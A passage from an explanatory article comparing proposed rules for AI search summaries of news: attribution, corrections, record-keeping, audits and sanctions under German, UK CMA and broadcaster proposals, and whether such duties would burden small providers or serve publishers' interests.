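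| Attribution | Correct and checkable source for every key claim | Original source visible and verifiable | Named and linked sources | Reasonable steps to make it clear and accurate, with access to the source | OpenAI cites "clear links, and attribution" |
| Correction | No procedure | No demand | No special procedure; a representative receives legal documents | Google explains how to flag errors; no complaints process | Apple and Google accept reports from users |
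| Record-keeping | No rule | No demand | Openness about training and selection, but no log of answers | Reports on compliance, but no stated duty to log answers | Google's report form captures the search and its results |
| Outside audit | No rule, though the EBU wants monitoring | No demand | Supervision by media authorities | None at first; the CMA can order an expert report | No commitment in these statements |
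| Sanction | None | None | Action by media authorities and liability under general law | CMA investigation | None in these statements |

Attribution has the most support and is the easiest duty to check, because anyone can open a link and compare the summary with the source. It also directly benefits publishers. Correction and record-keeping have the least support, although someone who wants a correction often must first prove what the summary said. None of the four outside proposals appears to require a company to keep a copy of what it showed a reader.

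The German proposal is strongest on responsibility and the UK rules on supervision, so the two would fit together reasonably well. Even combined, they would not set a deadline for the company to answer the head teacher.

### Would strict duties do more harm than good?

Companies warn that strict rules could end a service that is right most of the time. These products are valuable to people who have little time or need news in another language. A company that faces a penalty for every error may stop answering sensitive questions.

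How serious this risk is depends on the duty. A company can name its sources correctly, answer complaints and keep logs without withdrawing any good answers. An obligation to take every technically possible measure carries more risk, since having an editor read every text is technically possible. Oster and Busch limit the obligation to "necessary" measures and leave the details to the provider, but companies would still have to guess what a court might consider necessary. A more precise rule could require an automatic check against the source for any claim that a named person has committed a crime, and set less strict requirements for football scores.

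A more basic worry is that state standards for news text would require officials to decide which opinions a fair answer includes. One of the audit's questions, for example, was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and few people would want a government with a stake in the answer to enforce the toolkit's requirement for context.

Oster and Busch argue that companies that run AI search can claim freedom of expression, because that freedom includes the choice of how to communicate. But German constitutional law does not protect knowingly or demonstrably false statements of fact, and they argue that these include text attributing invented words to a real person. A rule against misattribution is therefore much safer constitutionally than a rule about balance. An official can enforce it by comparing the summary with its source, without taking a position on the politics involved.

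Their proposal on prominence is more troubling. They want AI search to make especially trustworthy sources, such as public broadcasters, easy to find. Whoever chooses these sources could leave out an outlet that annoys them.

Small companies complain instead that Google can afford compliance staff and regular reports, while a start-up with three employees may have to close or buy its summaries from a larger rival. The CMA avoids this problem by regulating only Google. The German category has no obvious exemption for small providers, so it could strengthen the companies whose power worries Oster and Busch.

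A false accusation on a small site can ruin someone in a small town as thoroughly as one on a large site. It makes sense to reduce the paperwork for small providers without reducing their responsibility for what they publish. Giving a contact address and linking to a source cost very little, and a start-up that can't afford to check generated text can show the outlet's own headline instead. Regulators could reserve audits and annual reports for products with large audiences.

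Nearly everyone pressing for these rules stands to gain from them. Two of the campaign's five principles concern permission and the value of news, and the CMA expects its controls to strengthen publishers when they negotiate with Google. It has said it may introduce further measures to ensure a "fair exchange of value". The toolkit also contains a rule that happens to suit its authors' employers. It correctly lists paywalled sources among those that readers can't easily check, but newspapers depend on paywalls and public broadcasters mostly don't.

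The complaints can still be true. Anyone can open the article that ChatGPT cited and see that Svyrydenko, not Zelensky, called the deal balanced and fair. Publishers also have a reasonable case for payment, since The Keyword cites figures showing that traffic from Google to publishers fell by roughly a third in the year to November 2025. But payment is a separate matter from accuracy, because a company can misreport an article it paid for or accurately summarize one it used without permission.

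A licence fee or an opt-out would do nothing for someone who owns no newspaper, such as the head teacher. Clear attribution would help her a little, because it would lead her to the article that the overview misrepresented. She would gain most from a complaints process that required a reply by a deadline and was open to the people a summary describes as well as to publishers.
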